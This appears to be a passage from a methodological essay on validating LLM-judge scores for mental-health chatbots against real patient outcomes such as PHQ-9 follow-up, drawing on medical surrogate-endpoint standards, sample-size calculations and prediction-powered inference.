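| Model answers a patient's single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Model talks back and forth with a patient | 64% | 19 points |
| Patient decides, after talking to the model | 34% | 30 points |

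A better benchmark could have revealed the first 31 points of the drop, because they came from how patients describe their problems. The last 30 points appeared only when people made the decision themselves. That figure is the remainder, so it may include the effects of untested differences in the conversations, and the split would not be the same in another study.

The developer makes one task assumption, that her simulated users hold back as much as real people do. She also makes two outcome assumptions, that the woman who dreads her talk will try the exercise version A suggests and that trying it will help. Her judge can score the suggestion but can't assess whether the woman will try the exercise or whether it will help her.

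Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" stating who wrote the examples, whether they have several turns, and what outcome they measure. A developer would then mark which answers hold for her own product. Nobody has tested whether the cards improve decisions, but the recommendation to check the task assumptions first is sensible, because checking them against a few real conversations takes much less effort than a month of follow-up.

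### Following up some of the users

The developer should choose one main outcome and one follow-up interval before she collects any data. The PHQ-9 suits a chatbot for people with depression, and the WHO-5 suits one for everyday support. Since both cover the past two weeks, she could follow up after four weeks.

She also has to fix the score in advance, including the judge, its prompt and the rule for combining several conversations with the same person. If she tried 20 scores unrelated to each other or to the outcome, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Scoring only conversations from the first few days is safest, before much improvement could raise the score.

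Next, she needs to decide whom to invite. Suppose 70% of new users have mild symptoms, 20% moderate and 10% severe. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 people with severe symptoms, so she could invite equal numbers from each group at random and weight the results afterwards. If the groups improve by 1, 4 and 6 points, the unweighted average is 3.7, but the average for her actual users is

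0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.1

She shouldn't select people by their quality score, though. Following up only the best and worst conversations would exaggerate the correlation.

The analysis should adjust for each person's baseline. Someone who starts at 20 on the PHQ-9 has more room to improve than someone who starts at 6, and their conversations may also score differently because the problems discussed are harder. The developer can predict the follow-up PHQ-9 from the baseline and the quality score, and see how much the quality score improves the prediction over baseline alone. Adjusting for baseline also makes a comparison between versions more precise. If baseline and follow-up scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance in follow-up scores and reduces the number of users needed by the same percentage.

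Dropout can undermine a test of a quality score against outcomes. England's Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme reduced the problem by having patients complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, as the counsellors in Duncan and colleagues' school trial did with the ORS. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* reports that among patients with at least two sessions, over 99% at one of the first two sites and 88% at the other had scores from before and after treatment. The same sites gave another questionnaire only at the start and end, and far fewer patients completed it. *Improving access to psychological therapy* found that patients who skipped the final questionnaire tended to have improved less.

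Before the programme, services had outcomes for less than 40% of patients and probably overestimated how much they helped, according to *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*. Suppose 40% of the developer's users answer and have improved by 6 points, while the 60% who don't answer have improved by 3. She would report an average improvement of 6 points, but the true average is 4.2. A short weekly questionnaire would at least give her a last score for many of the people who leave. She should also report how many people she invited, how many answered each time, and how the baseline and quality scores of those who left compare with the scores of those who stayed.

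### How many users and how many systems

The number of users depends on how strong a correlation the developer hopes to detect. For a correlation *r*, the usual formula for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is

N = (2.80 ÷ C)² + 3, where C = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.2, C is 0.203 and N is 194. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* found that about 17% of participants in smartphone chatbot studies dropped out. People in a study have usually agreed to take part and may be paid, so the table also includes a case where 60% of ordinary users don't answer.

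| Correlation to detect | Users with outcomes | Users to recruit if 17% drop out | Users to recruit if 60% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 103 | 213 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 234 | 485 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 944 | 1,958 |

Even 194 users would give only a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.33, so the score might explain less than 1% or more than 10% of the variation in outcomes. Recruiting more people replaces the users lost to dropout but doesn't remove the bias that dropout causes.

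A study of individual users would show whether the score predicts which of them improve. To learn whether higher-scoring systems help people more, researchers have to treat each system, rather than each user, as one data point. Suppose they randomly assign people to ten chatbots, and the chatbots' average scores correlate at 0.6 with their users' average improvement. To find the 95% confidence interval, they convert 0.6 to 0.69 with Fisher's z-transformation, add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(10 − 3) = 0.74, and convert the results back to correlations. The interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with no relationship. They would need about 20 systems for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

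More users per system would still help, because noisy averages weaken the correlation. If the systems' true average improvements have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each system has 100 users whose improvements have a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the variance in the observed averages is noise. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.42, even if the quality scores had no error.

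### What medicine requires of a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers have long replaced slow outcomes with quick ones, and one of their failures led to deaths. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors had reason to hope they would prevent deaths. But the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged that nobody knew whether the drugs did.

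The trial took patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned 1,498 of them to one of the two drugs or a placebo. It ended early, after patients had been followed for an average of ten months. Premature beats were a real warning sign, but suppressing them with these drugs made patients 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. A low judge score could also be a real warning sign, and a change that raises the score, such as training a model on it, could still harm users.

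Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal requirements to the statistician Ross Prentice, who proposed in 1989 that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers use to check this. The right-hand column applies them to a trial in which the developer randomly assigns users to version A or B.

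| Condition | For the judge's score |
|---|---|
| The treatment improves the clinical outcome | Users of version A have lower PHQ-9 scores a month later than users of version B |
| The treatment improves the surrogate | Version A's conversations also score higher |
| The surrogate and the outcome correlate | Users with higher-scoring conversations improve more |
| Adjusting for the surrogate removes the treatment's effect on the outcome | Among users whose conversations scored the same, the version makes no difference |

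The last condition is the hardest to meet and the easiest to misjudge. Suppose version A's users improve by 1 point more on the PHQ-9 than version B's, and version A's conversations average 0.5 points higher on the quality score. Among users of the same version, each extra point on the quality score goes with another 0.8 points of improvement. The score then accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points of version A's advantage and leaves 0.6 points, most of the difference, unexplained.

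With about 250 users per version, the standard error would be about 0.45, so the full 1-point advantage would be statistically significant but the remaining 0.6 would not. The score would pass the test only because the trial was too small to detect the part of the advantage that the score did not capture.

A larger trial wouldn't remove every problem. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria don't account for causes that the surrogate and the outcome share. A user's motivation, for example, could affect both the quality score and the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial reports, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

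Researchers therefore prefer to look across many trials. Each trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and researchers check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. For a judge score, each trial would compare two versions of a chatbot. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85. With ten trials, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.96 to meet that standard, and no quality score for AI conversations has evidence close to it.

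Weir and Taylor also describe a hierarchy of evidence. The lowest level is a plausible biological reason to expect a link between surrogate and outcome, and the middle level is a correlation between the two across patients. The highest level is evidence from randomised trials that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. By analogy, most judge scores are at the lowest level. Alliance ratings reach the middle level because they correlated with later improvement among users of the chatbot Ash. The highest level also requires trials of the same class of treatment, so studies of human therapists wouldn't be enough to place a chatbot score there.

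Surrogate endpoints in medicine often fall short of the field's own standard. A review of 194 American cancer drug authorisations based on surrogates found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of them. A separate study found that trials with surrogate endpoints reported treatment effects 28% to 48% larger than trials with final outcomes. So even if a developer finds a link between her score and the PHQ-9, a large gain in the score may not mean an equally large gain for users.

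### From a correlation to a release decision

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software. It proves that a score can satisfy Prentice's main condition within every trial even though gains in the score don't predict which changes help users. Gains can also predict which changes help when the score fails that condition. A correlation between scores and outcomes among users of version A therefore can't show that a higher-scoring next version will help people more.

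A team deciding whether to release a change can use the smallest score gain that makes a real benefit likely enough, which medical researchers call the surrogate threshold effect. Schultzberg gives the example of an invented customer support chatbot whose score gains explain 60% of the variation in real gains, a far stronger relationship than anyone has shown for therapy. A team willing to accept a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help could release it without a trial if the score rose by at least 2.94 percentage points. Only 14% of changes would reach that threshold, and another 6% would score badly enough to reject. The remaining 80% would still need a trial with users.

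He also tried the method on 183 real tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The ratings were highly reliable, but changes in them explained only about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks, so the method recommended a real test for every headline. This was a deliberately hard case, because clear headlines may not be the ones people click on, but it still shows that a precise measure can be almost useless for the decision at hand.

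The result also depends on which past changes are included, because combining two groups of changes can produce a strong correlation even if the score and outcomes are uncorrelated within each group. For example, new models might raise both the score and users' wellbeing, while prompt edits do little to either. The score would then appear to work in the combined data, but it couldn't help the developer choose between two prompts.

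### Combining a few outcomes with many scores

A score that can't replace outcomes might still make a small number of them go further. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine a few measured outcomes with a large number of predictions. The developer would score every conversation, follow up a random sample of users, and use the scores to correct for any luck in who was sampled:

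estimate = average improvement of the sample + λ × (average score of everyone − average score of the sample)

Here λ (lambda) is roughly how much improvement goes with one extra point on the score. Suppose 100 of version A's users improved by 4.0 points on average, and their conversations averaged 3.7 out of 5. All 5,000 of version A's conversations averaged 3.6, so the sample had slightly better conversations than usual. If λ is 1.5, the estimate is

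4.0 + 1.5 × (3.6 − 3.7) = 3.85

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed λ, the estimate remains unbiased even if the scores are badly biased. A judge that rates every conversation a point too high adds a point to both averages, so the error cancels. But the sample must be random. If only satisfied users answer the questionnaire, the method can't correct for all the ways they differ from other users.

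Chen, Guo and Li (2026) calculated in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, when there are many more scores than outcomes, using the scores reduces the required follow-up sample by a fraction of about the square of the correlation between scores and outcomes. In Inaba's role-played counselling sessions, clients' ratings correlated at 0.27 with falling distress. A score that correlated equally well with real outcomes would reduce the sample by 0.27², or about 7%.

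Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 PHQ-9 points between versions A and B, and the standard deviation of improvement is 5 points.

| Correlation between score and outcome | Reduction | Users with outcomes needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| No scores used | – | 175 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 173 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 162 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 131 |
| 0.67 | 45% | 97 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 34 |

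Scoring thousands of conversations would spare her 13 follow-ups per version. Scoring even more wouldn't help much, because Chen and colleagues found that the benefit levels off at around 10 to 20 scored cases for every measured outcome.

The reduction in confirmed outcomes needed can be even smaller when the outcome is rare, such as a suicide attempt. In one of their examples, only 1.8% of skin images showed melanoma. The best model ranked a random image of melanoma above a random image of a harmless lesion 83% of the time, but it reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

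With very few outcomes, the method can make the estimate worse, because the developer estimates λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the scores help only if the correlation is at least 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where *n* is the number of measured outcomes. The developer therefore needs at least 16 outcomes if the correlation is 0.27, and at least 102 if it is 0.1.

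An estimate of symptoms could reduce follow-up more than an estimate of quality. The model in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* predicted PHQ-9 scores with a correlation of 0.67, which would reduce the sample needed by 45% if it held for the developer's users. But the model estimates how depressed someone is around the time of the conversation. To estimate their symptoms a month later, the developer would need another conversation from that time, and people who had stopped using the chatbot wouldn't have one. The baseline questionnaire is a more practical way to reduce follow-up, since every participant has already filled it in.

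### Testing the score on a new version

Even if the score predicts improvement among version A's users, the developer still has to check that it does so for version C's. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose learning the relationship between score and outcome on one system, then checking it against a small sample of outcomes from each new system. Suppose the relationship from version A predicts that version C's users will improve by an average of 4.0 points, but the developer follows up a random 60 of them and finds an average improvement of 2.5. With a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 0.65, so the prediction is 2.3 standard errors above the observed average. The developer should stop using that relationship for version C. She should either collect enough outcomes to learn a new one or make no claim about how much version C's users improve.

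Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five systems, and the audit caught the one they had made deliberately unhelpful. They used ratings by GPT-5, a stronger language model, as the true values. In 50 repeated runs, none of the 95% intervals they calculated from raw judge scores contained the true value. The experiment shows that the method can predict GPT-5's ratings from a cheaper model's scores, but not how well it would predict whether people feel better.

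A judge can also be less accurate on a new version than on the old one. Suppose it passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones. If version C raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65% and the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the pass rate will rise by 1.7 percentage points. But if the judge passes only 87% of version C's good replies, perhaps because they are blunter, the pass rate will fall by 0.25 points. Schultzberg describes the general case and points out that scoring more conversations only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Clinicians' ratings of conversations from both versions would reveal the problem.

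Testing version C on simulated users and skipping the follow-up would require two assumptions instead of one, as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains. The simulation must predict people's short-term reactions, and those reactions must predict the long-term outcome. The second assumption is doubtful even with real people, because mood after a chat has already proved a poor guide to wellbeing weeks later.

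The checks have to continue after release. If the developer releases high-scoring versions without follow-up, she collects no outcomes for the versions she trusts most, so she wouldn't find out if the score stopped predicting improvement. Schultzberg recommends running randomised trials on a random share of the changes that a team would otherwise release on the score alone.

### What each claim requires

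The developer will eventually have to describe her chatbot to users, clinicians or a regulator, and her evidence determines what she can claim about it.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "It follows the rubric" | Scores for a random sample of real conversations, from trained clinicians or from a judge that matched them on conversations it wasn't tuned on | High scores with simulated users only |
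| "Clinicians prefer it" | Clinicians who don't know which version is which compare whole conversations, and the report gives each one's preference and how far they agreed | A language model's preference, or clinicians' ratings of single replies |
| "Users improve" | The same questionnaire before use and some weeks later, from a random sample of users, with dropout reported | Thank-you messages, star ratings, or a questionnaire that a model filled in |
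| "It causes improvement" | Random assignment to the chatbot or a comparison group, with outcomes from both groups | Improvement without a comparison group, or better results among heavier users |
| "A higher score means a better version for users" | Many randomised comparisons in which gains in the score predicted gains in the outcome, and a successful check on a new version | Agreement with clinicians, or a correlation among users of one version |
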